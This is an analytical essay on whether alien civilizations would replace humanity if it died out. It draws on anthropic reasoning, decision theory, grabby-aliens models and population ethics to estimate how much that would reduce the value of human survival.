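Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly picked from the observers who actually exist. Somebody wakes up however the coin lands, so waking up is no evidence about the coin, and the probability of tails stays at 50%. Under the self-indication assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly picked from all the observers who might have existed. Tails would produce ten times as many observers as heads, so its probability rises to 10/11, or about 91%.

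Suppose you learn that you are in room 1, which is occupied whether the coin lands heads or tails. On self-sampling, heads becomes 91% likely, because on tails only one person in ten would be in that room. On self-indication, heads returns to 50%, because the evidence from your room number cancels the evidence from your existence. Self-sampling therefore leads us to favor worlds where our situation is typical, and self-indication leads us to favor worlds where many people share it.

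If the universe is large enough, a civilization exactly like ours exists somewhere even if civilizations are extremely rare. The mere fact that we exist is then no evidence under self-sampling that civilizations are common, but very strong evidence under self-indication. Finnveden compares a universe with one civilization for every 10²⁰ stars to an equally large one with one for every 10³⁰. The first contains ten billion times as many copies of us, so under self-indication our existence multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by ten billion.

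Bostrom's best-known objection to self-indication imagines physicists preparing an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers. A philosopher who accepts self-indication tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. Most people find this absurd. Self-sampling has a different weakness. Its answer depends on the reference class, the group of observers from which we imagine ourselves picked at random, and there is no generally accepted rule for choosing one.

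### What we should count when we choose

Kment distinguishes two theories of choice in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. An option's merit depends on what we believe it would cause, according to causal decision theory, or on what it would be evidence for, according to evidential decision theory.

Suppose a gene causes both a taste for coffee and heart disease, while coffee itself is harmless. Wanting a cup may be evidence that you'll get heart disease, but a causal decision theorist drinks it anyway, because abstaining wouldn't change your genes.

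Suppose an exact copy of you is in another room, and each of you can either keep $10 or have $100 sent to the other. A causal decision theorist keeps the $10, because doing so leaves you $10 richer whatever your copy does. But your copy will almost certainly do what you do, so sending the $100 is evidence that you will get $100 yourself, and an evidential decision theorist sends it. Kment thinks that some cases support causal decision theory and others support evidential decision theory, and that we need a new account to get all of them right.

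Anthropic decision theory, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2011, applies the reasoning about your copy to cases like the coin toss. You leave the probability of tails at 50% but choose as though you were choosing for everyone in your position. Suppose each person who wakes up can pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 on tails. If everyone buys, the one person who wakes on heads loses $60, and the ten who wake on tails gain $400 in total. Someone who wants the largest total should therefore buy, but someone who cares about average winnings should decline, because the average is equally likely to be a $60 loss or a $40 gain.

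Someone who accepts self-indication and considers only their own winnings also buys, because they think tails is 91% likely. Finnveden notes that self-indication and anthropic decision theory always lead to the same choices in such cases if we care about totals. But we shouldn't combine them, because that would count the extra people twice. If the ticket cost $95, the group would lose $95 on heads and gain only $50 on tails, so it should decline. Someone who raised the probability of tails to 91% and also counted ten buyers would accept this losing bet.

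### Two possible universes

Suppose there is a 60% chance that we are alone and a 40% chance that the universe is crowded. If we are alone, our descendants would get all the space they could reach, and nobody else would use it if we weren't there. If the universe is crowded, our descendants would get only 5% of that space, and others would take 95% of their share if we weren't there.

| What we weight by | Weight of "alone" | Weight of "crowded" | Average displaced share |
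|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| Probability × space | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Probability × space × copies of us | 0.6 | 20 | 0.92 |

The plain average of the displaced share is 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.38. Weighting by space, as the formula requires, gives the crowded universe only about 3% of the weight, so the displaced share falls to 0.03.

Suppose the crowded universe also contains 1,000 times as many copies of us. If we are in effect choosing for all of them, the crowded case's weight rises from 0.02 to 20. That is 97% of the total, so the displaced share rises to 0.92. The chance that the universe is crowded is still 40%, but most of the space our choice affects is now in the crowded case. With only about 33 times as many copies, the displaced share would be one half.

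On self-indication we get 0.92 too, even if we count only what we cause ourselves. The 1,000 copies then raise the probability of the crowded universe from 40% to 99.85%, and weighting by space does the rest. So a causal decision theorist gets the low figure only by also denying that our existence is evidence of a crowded universe:

| | Our existence isn't evidence | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
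| We count only what we cause | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| We count what all our copies do | 0.92 | 0.95, with copies counted twice |

More can be at stake overall even when the displaced share is high. In the example, one unit is all the space we could reach. If everyone uses space equally well, our survival adds about 0.6 units when we ignore copies and 1.6 when we count them. But the total space that our descendants might use well or badly rises much more, from 0.62 units to 20.6. Counting copies therefore makes survival less important compared with improving how our descendants use their space, even though the survival of all the copies together is worth more than ours alone.

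### Finnveden's estimate

Finnveden accepts anthropic decision theory and assumes that we care about total value. The post starts with a deliberately pessimistic guess that life typically arises on one in 10¹⁰⁰ planets, though the uncertainty spans many tens of orders of magnitude. It then adjusts for the number of copies of us and for the fact that nobody has reached our galaxy.

The number of copies rises in proportion to how common expanding civilizations are. The chance that none would have reached us yet falls exponentially. If every order of magnitude was equally likely beforehand, the product of the two gives the weight of each possibility:

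| Average number of civilizations that would have reached us by now | Relative number of copies of us | Chance that none has | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.0005 |

The weight peaks where we would expect one civilization to have arrived, and falls quickly beyond that point. The initial guess therefore matters surprisingly little. When Finnveden moved the center of that guess from one origin of life per 10¹⁰⁰ planets to one per planet, the median frequency of expanding civilizations rose by less than 3%.

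At that median frequency, the displaced share in the simulation is near 100%. The average is much lower because we would get far more space if civilizations were somewhat rarer. Averaged over all frequencies, our descendants get 5% of the reachable universe. Without us, others would have filled 64% of that space, and the rest, 1.8% of the reachable universe, would have stayed empty.

Finnveden also varied the assumptions. The displaced share falls to 51% if probes never regain the speed they lose, and to 49% if habitable planets formed early and civilizations appear on them quickly. It rises to 81% if planets formed late and civilizations take longer to appear than ours did. Counting copies gives this late scenario about 7.5 times as much weight as the main one, so the true average may be above 64%. In reply to a comment, Finnveden expressed little confidence in the exact frequencies but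 thought the displaced share was probably between 30% and 95%.

This reasoning assumes that a universe with more copies of us also has more civilizations near each copy, which may not be true. If life appeared only on planets almost exactly like Earth, but always appeared on those, there would be a great many copies of us, yet the space around each of them might be empty. Finnveden answers that we have no reason to think our own path to civilization is special, so if civilizations in general are ten times as common, we should expect civilizations like ours to be ten times as common too. That is reasonable as an average over what we don't know, and it seems unlikely to begin with that only near-twins of Earth ever produce life.

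### Cook's larger model

Tristan Cook extended Hanson and colleagues' model in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022). The extended model has eight uncertain quantities, including the number of hard steps, how long planets can stay habitable and how fast civilizations expand. Cook ran it with three sets of assumptions about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve and compared several ways of taking our existence into account.

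The table gives the chance that we are alone in the observable universe, assuming we would see any expanding civilization whose light had reached us. For anthropic decision theory, the figures are decision weights rather than probabilities.

| Approach | Evolution easier | Middle case | Evolution harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Anthropic decision theory, total value | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
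| Anthropic decision theory, average value | 70% | 89% | 94% |
| Self-sampling among civilizations that haven't expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| Self-sampling among all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |

The estimate depends far more on the choice of approach than on the assumptions about evolution. It also depends heavily on whether we care about total or average value. Someone who wants to raise the average quality of life has little influence over it in a crowded universe, just as one voter has little influence in a large electorate, so the cases where we are alone matter more to them.

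The self-sampling results contradict Hanson and colleagues, who implicitly use the same assumption to argue for a crowded universe. They explain our early appearance by a deadline for civilizations to emerge, but Cook finds it more likely that planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life, in which case we aren't early.

This depends less than one might expect on how confident we are about those planets. In one test, Cook began with a 0.3% chance that no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years. The self-sampling update raised this to 55%, and the chance that we are alone was still about 58%. In another test, Cook ruled out such short limits. The chance that we are alone was then 59% if we would see any expanding civilization whose light had reached us, and 40% if we know only that we aren't inside the territory of one.

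Cook also accuses Hanson and colleagues of changing the reference class partway through. They estimate the number of hard steps by comparing us with observers on planets that last about as long as Earth, but they call us early compared with all civilizations. If we use the wider comparison throughout and some planets last much longer than Earth, our early date is evidence that there were few hard steps, in which case we no longer look so early. This is a fair criticism of how they combine their evidence, though it doesn't show that the universe is empty.

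Katja Grace pointed out in 2010 that self-indication implies most civilizations like ours never expand. It leads us to expect many civilizations at our stage, but if many of them expanded, the sky would not look empty. In the simulated universe where observations like ours were most common, only 2.5% of civilizations at our stage went on to expand. That universe still had about 7,000 expanding civilizations in each region the size of the observable universe, and our descendants would get about 0.1% of the space that light from Earth could ever reach.

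Anthropic decision theory with total value gives more weight to a different sort of universe, because it takes into account how much each copy's descendants could do. In Cook's example, 90% of civilizations at our stage expand, there are only about 150 of them per observable universe, and our descendants would get 31% of the space that light from Earth could reach. Copies that never expand add almost nothing to the long-run total, so having many of them is no longer a reason to plan as if we will fail to expand.

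Interactions between civilizations can change the weights again. Cook considers a case where neighbors fight over all the space they can reach and the winner takes everything. Such a war wastes resources, so a high enough chance of it would lead someone who cares about total value to act as though we were alone. Trade pushes someone who cares about average value the other way, toward acting as though we have neighbors, because with enough good trading partners we could influence much more than our own territory.

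### Riché's estimates

Riché reports that others would recover 64% of our resources on a conservative estimate and 84% on a best guess, if our choices are evidence about what our exact copies do. Both figures come from Finnveden's and Cook's work, so they don't independently support it. The 64% is Finnveden's, and Riché got the 84% by measuring areas on Cook's published graph for anthropic decision theory with total value. The graph for self-indication gives about 90%, because self-indication weights universes by the number of copies and not by how much space each would get.

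Riché concludes that, under causal reasoning, others mostly wouldn't fill our space. The evidence is two rough upper limits, 1% from Finnveden's starting assumptions and 50% from Cook's. Even the 50% is less than it seems, since it isn't weighted by space. But Riché's causal reasoner also doesn't treat our existence as evidence that civilizations are common. A causal reasoner who accepted self-indication would get a high figure, as in the example of the two universes.

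### Whether distant copies should count

Cook cites the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that the nearest exact copy of you is about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ meters away. That is far outside the observable universe, which has a radius of less than 10²⁷ meters. No signal could ever pass between us and such a copy, so a causal decision theorist ignores it.

The argument for counting copies is that they can't act differently from us, at least until their circumstances diverge from ours. If I decide to neglect some danger, everyone with exactly my thoughts and evidence decides the same, so it seems strange to evaluate that decision as though it happened only once. I find out what my copies do by deciding, much as I do with the copy in the other room.

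This argument needs a universe large enough to contain copies of us. Current observations suggest that space is flat or nearly flat, which would make it very large or infinite. In a smaller universe, copies might not exist, but then we couldn't assume that somebody exactly like us would exist anyway. Our existence would be more likely if there were more civilizations, so even someone who rejects self-indication could take it as a reason to expect neighbors.

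An infinite universe would contain infinitely many copies of us whether civilizations were common or rare, so we couldn't say that one case has 1,000 times as many. Finnveden and Cook both consider a very large finite region and assume that the conclusions carry over to the infinite case. Cook adds that some ways of making ethics work in an infinite universe look more like caring about averages than about totals. On Cook's figures, that would move us back toward acting as though we were alone.

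### Being unsure which theory is right

In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché argues that replacement matters even if we have only some credence in evidential decision theory, because far more is at stake if our choice also settles what a vast number of copies do.

Suppose we are 90% confident in causal decision theory and 10% confident in evidential decision theory, and don't treat our existence as evidence. In the example of the two universes, the displaced share is 0.03 on the first theory and 0.92 on the second. If we treat the stakes as equal on both theories, the average is about 0.12. But if there are a million copies of us even in the emptier universe, and we count the value of what they all do, evidential decision theory far outweighs causal decision theory and the average is 0.92.

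Counting that value at its full size has some appeal, since a galaxy full of good lives is just as good wherever it is. But with enough copies, the result would be the same even if our confidence in evidential decision theory were one in a billion. It is hard to trust a method that lets us disregard a theory we are almost certain of just because another theory implies larger numbers. Nobody has found a method that avoids this problem without creating others.

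Doubts about self-indication lower the displaced share. Suppose we count only what we cause and are 90% confident in self-indication. The remaining 10% raises the chance that we are alone from 0.15% to about 6%. If we are alone, we would have twenty times as much space, so the displaced share falls from 0.92 to 0.41. At 50% confidence in self-indication, it falls to about 0.10. Even a small chance that self-indication is false can therefore lower the displaced share a great deal, just as a small chance that evidential decision theory is true can greatly raise it.

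My copies and I would handle this uncertainty the same way, but that doesn't show which way is right. The estimates of 64% and 84% are best read as conditional on the theories behind them. Someone who rejects those theories, or gives them only moderate weight and doesn't apply Riché's wager, should use a much lower figure.

### When the replacements reason as we do

If civilizations neglect their survival because they expect others to replace them, there may be none left to replace them. Whether this is a serious problem depends on which other civilizations would make the same choice.

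Our exact copies are much too far away to settle our galaxies, so their extinction would leave no gap in our region. Each copy would leave its space to its own neighbors, just as we would. If others would fill 95% of the space we left, they would also fill 95%, on average, of the space our copies left, so the loss would be 5% per copy however many copies there were.

Neighbors are different, because we would be relying on them. They evolved separately and are very unlikely to be exact copies of us, but they may still reason in similar ways. In the earlier case, two civilizations could each fill a region with 100 units of good or do ten units at home, and their choices were independent. If they are instead sure to choose alike, they get 100 units in total if both secure their survival and only 20 if both neglect it, so neither should rely on the other.

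Real choices are less drastic, and small ones don't cause the same trouble. Suppose each civilization has an 80% chance of surviving, and the region stays empty only if both die out:

| Who neglects survival | Each neglecter's chance of survival | Expected loss | Loss per neglecter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 79% | 0.20 units | 0.20 |
| Both | 79% | 0.41 units | 0.205 |
| One | 10% | 14 units | 14 |
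| Both | 10% | 77 units | 38.5 |

When two civilizations each give up one percentage point of their chance of survival, the loss is twice what one would cause alone, but they also do twice as much good with the effort they save. Each can therefore reason almost as if it were acting alone. When both give up nearly all their chance of survival, the loss is more than five times what one would cause alone, because neither is likely to survive to replace the other. Replacement can justify moving some effort away from survival, but the argument weakens as more civilizations act on it.

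Some neighboring civilizations may have already chosen whether to neglect their survival. In Cook's simulated universe with 7,000 expanding civilizations, those civilizations already hold about 22% of space. Nothing we do can change a choice they have already made, but an evidential decision theorist would still treat our choice as evidence about theirs as long as we don't know what they did.

Finnveden discusses this correlation in *Implications of ECL*. ECL stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, an idea Caspar Oesterheld introduced in 2017. If our choices are evidence about what distant agents do, we may have reason to promote their values, because doing so makes it more likely that they are promoting ours. So if we give a little less priority to extinction from causes other than AI, distant civilizations probably do too. Some of them will die out as a result, and neighbors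 who share our values may take over some of their space.

This could be a good trade even for the civilizations that take the extra risk. In Finnveden's example, one civilization shifts effort toward preventing AI takeover, which cuts that risk by 0.1 percentage points but raises the risk of extinction from other causes by 0.1001 percentage points. The civilization becomes slightly more likely to lose its future, but in about one case in a thousand, it leaves its neighbors empty space instead of space that a hostile AI controls.

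Finnveden expects the overall effect to be minor and doubts that it would even halve the value of preventing extinction from other causes, partly because others would fill only about two-thirds of our space. Finnveden would also be surprised if this sort of cooperation gave us reason to care more than half as much about a random alien civilization's values as about our own. Even if we cared half as much, our survival would keep about two-thirds of its value.

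DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, is more skeptical and thinks our choices may be much better evidence about agents who share our values than about those who don't. If so, we have less reason to expect trades with civilizations with very different values. But the neighbors we would most like to replace us, those who share our values, would also be the most likely to neglect their survival when we neglect ours. If such neighbors would have filled half of the 64% in Finnveden's estimate and all of them died out too, the share of our space that others filled could fall to 32%.

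## How good the replacements would be

The value of our survival also depends on *a/v*, the good that others would do with a galaxy relative to what our descendants would do with it. We can't get this ratio from astronomy, and we can only guess at both of its terms, because we know of only one technological species and it hasn't settled a galaxy. Some people think that a single example gives us no reason to expect others to do more or less good than our descendants. Others think our values depend so much on our biology and history that most other civilizations would be poor substitutes.

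### Why civilizations might be alike

Riché calls the first view the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* defines it as the claim that our descendants would do about as much good per unit of resources as other civilizations that settle space. This could be true because we know too little about how a civilization's ancestors affect its distant future to expect one civilization to do better than another. It could also be true because so few kinds of species can settle space that those that do have a lot in common.

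Riché develops the second idea in *The Convergent Path to the Stars* (2025). On this account, what matters is the character of the few individuals who most influence what a civilization becomes as it spreads. On Earth, they might be the ten most influential people in AI, or the top 10,000 if power is less concentrated. These individuals have won a long series of contests, each of which narrows the range of possible winners.

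Life that uses carbon and water probably produces civilizations sooner than any other kind, so its civilizations settle most of the available space. It needs a planet large enough to keep its atmosphere and plate tectonics, but not so large that the atmosphere blocks the light. The species that comes to dominate such a planet probably lives on land, has a large brain and learns easily from others of its kind. Riché expects the most successful societies after that to be those that value science and economic freedom.

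The winners might also have feelings and morals similar to ours. Animals anywhere have to eat, reproduce and avoid injury, and something like pleasure and pain would help them do it. The biologist Martin Nowak has described five ways cooperation can evolve, such as helping relatives and returning favors, and none of them seems unique to humans. Any society that attempts large projects also has to deal with members who take the benefits without contributing. Societies that cooperate badly may destroy themselves before they reach other stars.

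This argument gives more reason to expect similar abilities than similar aims. Every contest selects for traits that help a civilization spread, but civilizations with those traits could still do very different things with a galaxy. A society can be inventive and fair to its own members while caring nothing about anyone else. The United States was rich and growing fast while it still had millions of slaves. Riché doesn't claim that aliens would have our values, and the post leaves the counterarguments aside.

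Any resemblance that evolution produces between aliens and us may also fade. One commenter on Tabarrok's post thought that evolutionary theory and game theory could tell us something about naturally evolved aliens, but much less once they began to redesign themselves and build AI. They would probably do both before settling other galaxies. But our descendants probably would too, and they may have as little in common with us as the aliens have with their own ancestors.

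### What we can conclude from ignorance

Riché starts from the principle of mediocrity, the assumption that our civilization is typical unless we have information that sets it apart. Tabarrok similarly writes that even after finding one alien civilization, we would have far too little data to expect humans to be anything but close to average.

But not knowing who would do better is different from having evidence that both would do equally well. Suppose others are equally likely to do half as much good as we would or one and a half times as much. The average ratio is 1, although the two civilizations are certain to differ. With a displaced share of 0.64, our survival therefore keeps an average of 36% of the value it would have in an empty universe. If we learned the true ratio, that figure would change to 68% if others would do less good than us, or 4% if they would do more. Assuming a ratio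 of 1 may be the best we can do for now, but learning the true ratio would be very valuable.

Averaging the ratio *a/v* can also mislead us. Imagine that one civilization would do ten times as much good as the other, and we have no idea which. Then *a/v* is either 10 or 0.1, which average about 5, so the others seem to be five times as good as we are. But they could use the same method to conclude that we are five times as good as they are. We avoid this by averaging the amounts of good before dividing. Each side's expected good is then the same, and the ratio is 1.

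Riché adds that because we are so uncertain about the far future, humanity would have to be very unusual for us to expect it to do much better or worse than others. Whether this is right depends on what we are uncertain about. Suppose compassionate founders would make a civilization 20% better if their influence lasted. Not knowing how many people a galaxy can support doesn't change that, because it affects civilizations with and without such founders equally. But if there is only a 10% chance that the founders' character has any lasting influence, the expected gap shrinks to 2%. So Riché's argument works only if the founders' character probably stops mattering, and a civilization with the technology to make its values permanent could prevent that.

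A participant in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025) called the hypothesis implausible for another reason. People today can partly steer humanity's future toward what they judge best, but they have no control over aliens. Riché correctly replied that the hypothesis is about how much good each civilization would do on average, not how much we can change. Steering our own future raises *v*, which is worthwhile whoever would replace us. Aliens presumably have reformers too, whose efforts are worth less than ours only if they steer toward something worse. The objection therefore depends on whether aliens' values would be as good as ours.

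### Whether good values are peculiar to humans

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the replacements to be worse by our standards. They think we should act on the preferences we would have after ideal reflection, and that these preferences probably depend partly on human culture or the structure of the human brain. A civilization that can settle space can shape it to its own preferences, so a difference in preferences would have large effects.

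Brauner and Grosse-Holz don't expect other civilizations to want the opposite of what we want. There are so many possible things to care about that a civilization with different values would probably care about things that are neutral to us. But it could still do harm as a side effect, as we do when we factory farm animals because we want cheap meat, not because we want to hurt them. They therefore assume that others would do less good for each unit of harm than we would.

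How much this matters depends on how good our own future would be, because a civilization that is only slightly good on balance loses most of its value when it gets a little worse. Assuming that the total of good and harm is the same for our descendants and for others, if our descendants would do three units of good for every unit of harm, and others half as much good per unit of harm, *a/v* is only 0.4. If our descendants would do ten units of good for every unit of harm, the same halving gives 0.81.

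Moderate differences can compound if a good future needs many things to go right. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) considers value as a product of factors. With five factors, if our descendants achieved 90% of what was possible on each and others achieved 70%, our descendants would get 59% of the possible value and the others 17%, a ratio of 0.28. But this is a reason to prefer humans only if we would do better on most of the factors. If we would also achieve only 70% on each, the ratio would be 1, and both civilizations would miss out on most of the possible value.

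Several people who read a draft of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's article disagreed with its premise. They expected that their own values, after reflection, wouldn't depend on anything specific to humans.

Two commenters on Tabarrok's post had a similar disagreement about utilitarianism. One argued that even a 20% chance that utilitarian values are an accident of being human is enough to favor a human future, other things being equal. The other replied that this was much too strong as a guide to action, because countless other considerations bear on the choice and it matters how likely each is. The first doubted that the exact probability mattered within a realistic range.

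Each of them is right about a different question. Suppose aliens would do as much good as we would if they shared these values, and none if they didn't. Then *a/v* is 0.8 if there is a 20% chance that the values are peculiar to humans, and 0.2 if there is an 80% chance. Either way, we should prefer that humans get a given galaxy. But with a displaced share of 0.64, our survival keeps 49% of its value in the first case and 87% in the second, a big difference to someone deciding how much to spend on it.

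Another comment in the same discussion weakens the case for humans. If our values are arbitrary, our own descendants are unlikely to keep them for billions of years. If values were unique to humans in 20% of cases, and our descendants had only an even chance of keeping them in those cases, the ratio would rise from 0.8 to 0.89.

Part of the disagreement is about moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. If it is true, aliens might discover the same moral truths we do, much as they would discover the same mathematics. Finnveden notes that people who reject realism have a reason to expect less of aliens, since other humans are more likely than aliens to share their values. He adds that goals might converge anyway.

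Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, mentions that different human value systems have strong similarities, such as the belief that suffering is bad, and that this is a possible sign of moral truths that people can discover. But humans are all one species with much the same nervous system, so they might agree about suffering even if there were no moral truths. Anthis also points out that those who discovered such truths might not care about them. For example, we might refuse to create suffering even if we learned that morality required it.

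Realism therefore doesn't guarantee that others would be as good as we are. Suppose half of all civilizations find the moral truth and act on it, and the rest do nothing of value. The ratio is 1 if our own chance is also one half, but 2 if it is only a quarter. Rejecting realism doesn't guarantee that others would be worse, either, because similar evolutionary pressures might give them values we would endorse. Whether or not realism is true, we have to estimate how likely each civilization is to end up with good values.

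### Doubts about humans

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes a 2021 passage in which DiGiovanni considers humanity's moral record. In our favor, people have extended moral concern from the tribe to humanity more broadly, and partly to other animals. The evidence against us is the exponential growth of factory farming, the genocides of the 19th and 20th centuries, and a readiness to plan attacks on one another that is unusual among primates.

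The bad parts of this record are good reasons to lower our estimate of *v*, but they show that a replacement would be better only if it would behave differently, and we have no comparable species to check that against. A species that can dominate its planet may need to be good at planned violence, and one that learns to farm may well farm animals. The comparison with other primates would be most useful if our successor were another ape, but even then we would have to guess how a few million years of evolution would change it.

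DiGiovanni also considers where impartial concern for others comes from. If it comes from cooperation and rational reflection, aliens who evolved to cooperate and reason would probably care about reducing suffering about as much as we do. But the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work suggests that impartial values are largely the product of particular cultures, in which case many alien civilizations might never develop them. DiGiovanni adds that economic forces common to many civilizations might produce such cultures, so this evidence doesn't clearly favor humans either.

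Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, thinks humans are probably more compassionate than a random replacement would be. He suggests that bonobos might have built a kinder civilization than ours, but that chimpanzees might have built a much less compassionate one, "not to mention killer whales". Humans value compassion a lot, and another species would probably value something else more.

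Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that a species would have to be peaceful to settle space, since one that fought endlessly wouldn't get that far. Tomasik answered that it might keep the peace through authoritarian rule, or through a strong loyalty to its own group that didn't extend to outsiders. That is also a good reply to much of Riché's argument, because a civilization can pass every test of cooperation and still treat the weak terribly.

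On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik writes that our descendants might be more humane than aliens but might also create more of what we recognize as sentience. The minds they built would probably resemble ours, so we would count more of their experience as suffering. He therefore doesn't conclude that there would be less suffering if humans rather than aliens settled space.

How much weight this deserves depends on why we recognize some minds more easily than others. If unfamiliar minds suffer just as much and we merely fail to notice, this consideration gives us no reason to prefer aliens. If the kind of suffering that matters requires a mind somewhat like ours, aliens would suffer less, but presumably they would also be less happy. That would give people more reason to want humans to survive if they expect our future to be good, and less if they expect it to be bad.

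Aliens might also do less good than our descendants without doing less harm. DiGiovanni points out that many people think a good future has to combine many things, such as knowledge, friendship and freedom, while pain is bad by itself. Aliens who cared about none of these goods might still cause plenty of pain. Suppose our descendants would do three units of good and one of harm. The ratio of the aliens' net value to ours would be 0.5 if they did half as much of both, but 0.25 if they did half as much good and just as much harm.

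### Soares's guesses

In 2022, Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave numerical estimates for some of these questions. He calls the estimates off-the-cuff and unstable.

Soares compares civilizations by what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He thinks a random alien species acting on such idealized wants would make our region of space far better than if it were left empty, and that aliens so cruel that we would prefer an empty universe are fairly rare. But he suspects the outcome would be orders of magnitude worse than what humans could achieve even without superintelligent AI, and he thinks humans with such AI on their side would do much better still.

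Soares argues that this isn't just favoritism toward our own species, because concern for all sentient beings is itself a human value that others may lack. He imagines a species like intelligent ants about to wipe out gentler creatures on a planet in its territory. A person who cares about everyone has good reason to want somebody else to control that planet. Soares would still like us to meet aliens someday, even though we would have less space, because he thinks company and trade would make the future richer.

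Much of his pessimism comes from doubt that most aliens would be sentient. He gives a probability of 25% to 33% that many advanced alien species are sentient, rather than few. He also sees about a one-in-four chance that his ideas about consciousness contain huge mistakes, in which case he doesn't know what probability to give.

Soares argues that intelligence might not require feeling by describing an imaginary time machine that tries random actions and resets the world until it gets a specified result. The machine could bring about very complicated outcomes without thinking or feeling anything, so consciousness isn't necessary in principle for achieving difficult goals. The example provides little evidence about whether evolution, which can't reset the world, often produces clever animals that feel nothing. Soares bases his answer to that question on his own theory of what happens in human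 brains, which he doesn't set out in full.

He also guesses that a third of technologically advanced species lose everything to an AI that doesn't share their values. We have to allow for the same danger to humans. Suppose aliens who kept control would do a hundredth as much good as humans who kept control. If neither faced this danger, *a/v* would be 0.01, and replacement would take away less than 1% of the value of our survival. But if two-thirds of aliens kept control, we had only a one-in-ten chance of doing so, and the AI systems created nothing of value, the ratio would be about 0.07. Soares is pessimistic about our chances and thinks some aliens may be better at keeping control than we are. A hive-like species, for example, might feel less pressure to rush.

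### From guesses to a ratio

Most of these disagreements are about whether a civilization would be sentient, whether it would share our values, and how much harm it would do. The following example uses illustrative numbers for these three factors, both for our descendants and for the civilizations that might replace us.

| | Our descendants | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of filling space with sentient beings | 90% | 50% |
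| If so, chance of sharing our considered values (1 unit of good per galaxy) | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of caring mostly about other things (0.2 units) | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of doing harm on balance (−1 unit) | 10% | 10% |
| Expected value per galaxy | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A civilization without sentient beings has a value of zero here. The chance of harm is the same in both columns because we can infer so little from human cruelty about how cruel others would be. For the others, the expected value is 0.5 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1), or 0.20. Dividing this by our 0.50 gives a ratio of 0.40. With a displaced share of 0.64, our survival keeps about 75% of its value.

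The next table changes the numbers for the others one at a time. When the chance of shared values or of harm changes, the chance that they care mostly about other things adjusts to keep the total at 100%.

| What changes | Low figure | *a/v* | High figure | *a/v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of sentience | 20% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.71 |
| Chance of shared values | 15% | 0.20 | 70% | 0.63 |
| Chance of harm | 2% | 0.49 | 25% | 0.22 |

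Sentience matters most, because without it nothing else the others do counts. Varying it across this range lowers the value of our survival from 90% of what it would be in an empty universe to 54%. Sentience would matter less if civilizations without feelings were also worth something. Soares finds it plausible that we would, on reflection, prefer a universe with such creatures and their strange cultures to an empty one. If they were worth even 0.2 units per galaxy, *a/v* would rise from 0.40 to 0.57.

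These results assume that a harmful civilization does as much harm as a good one does good. Someone who gives more weight to suffering, or who thinks intense suffering is easier to create than great happiness, should use a larger number for the harm, both for our descendants and for the others. At five units of harm per galaxy, the others' expected value is zero, so it no longer matters how likely they are to be sentient. At six, their expected value is negative, and it falls further as they become more likely to be sentient. Our descendants would still do about 0.05 units of good per galaxy on average, and keeping the others out would add about 0.03.

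## How other moral patients change the value of our survival

So far we have compared our descendants with others who might use the same galaxies. But the universe may also contain beings who would never take our place, such as civilizations too far away to reach us or the animals we would leave behind on Earth. Whether they change the value of our survival depends on whether we could affect them and on how we combine everyone's welfare to judge the world as a whole.

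### Share and difference

Tabarrok writes that if there are many morally valuable aliens, humanity's future becomes "a vanishingly small part of the morally valuable universe", and concludes that we should perhaps go back to giving more weight to near-term effects. But on the total view, value that exists with or without us cancels out when we compare our survival with our extinction, so a small share doesn't by itself make our extinction less bad. The table compares our share of total value with the difference our survival makes, assuming our descendants would settle 100 galaxies and do one unit of good in each.

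| Value created elsewhere | Our galaxies if we die out | Our share of all value if we survive | Difference our survival makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stay empty | 100% | 100 |
| 1 million units | Stay empty | 0.01% | 100 |
| 1 million units | Others fill 64 of them equally well | 0.01% | 36 |
| None | Another species from Earth fills them all equally well | 100% | 0 |

In the last row, we would be responsible for everything of value in the universe, yet our extinction would not reduce the total value in the long run.

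Aliens on a nearby planet would both reduce our share and make us easier to replace, but most aliens may be too far away to replace us. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, cite evidence that the whole universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we could reach. A civilization that set out now at our speed could reach some of the same galaxies as us only if it started within about twice our range, a region eight times as large as the one we could reach. If civilizations are equally common everywhere, at most about 5% of them could take anything we would have had, and the rest would reduce our share without replacing us.

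The philosopher Guy Kahane makes a related distinction in *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2014) between how valuable we are and how significant we are. Our significance depends on what else of value there is. Kahane argues that we might be immensely significant in the cosmos, despite being so small, if there is no other intelligent life. Thriving civilizations elsewhere would make us less significant without making any human life less valuable. That might reasonably change how we feel about our place in the universe, but on the total view it gives us no reason to do less to prevent our extinction.

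### Theories on which distant beings matter

On some other theories of population ethics, beings we can never affect do change the value of our survival. The simplest of these is the average view, on which an outcome is as good as the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Suppose *N* beings have an average welfare of *W*, and we add *n* beings with an average of *w*. The new average is (*NW* + *nw*)/(*N* + *n*), so the average changes by

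*n(w − W)/(N + n)*

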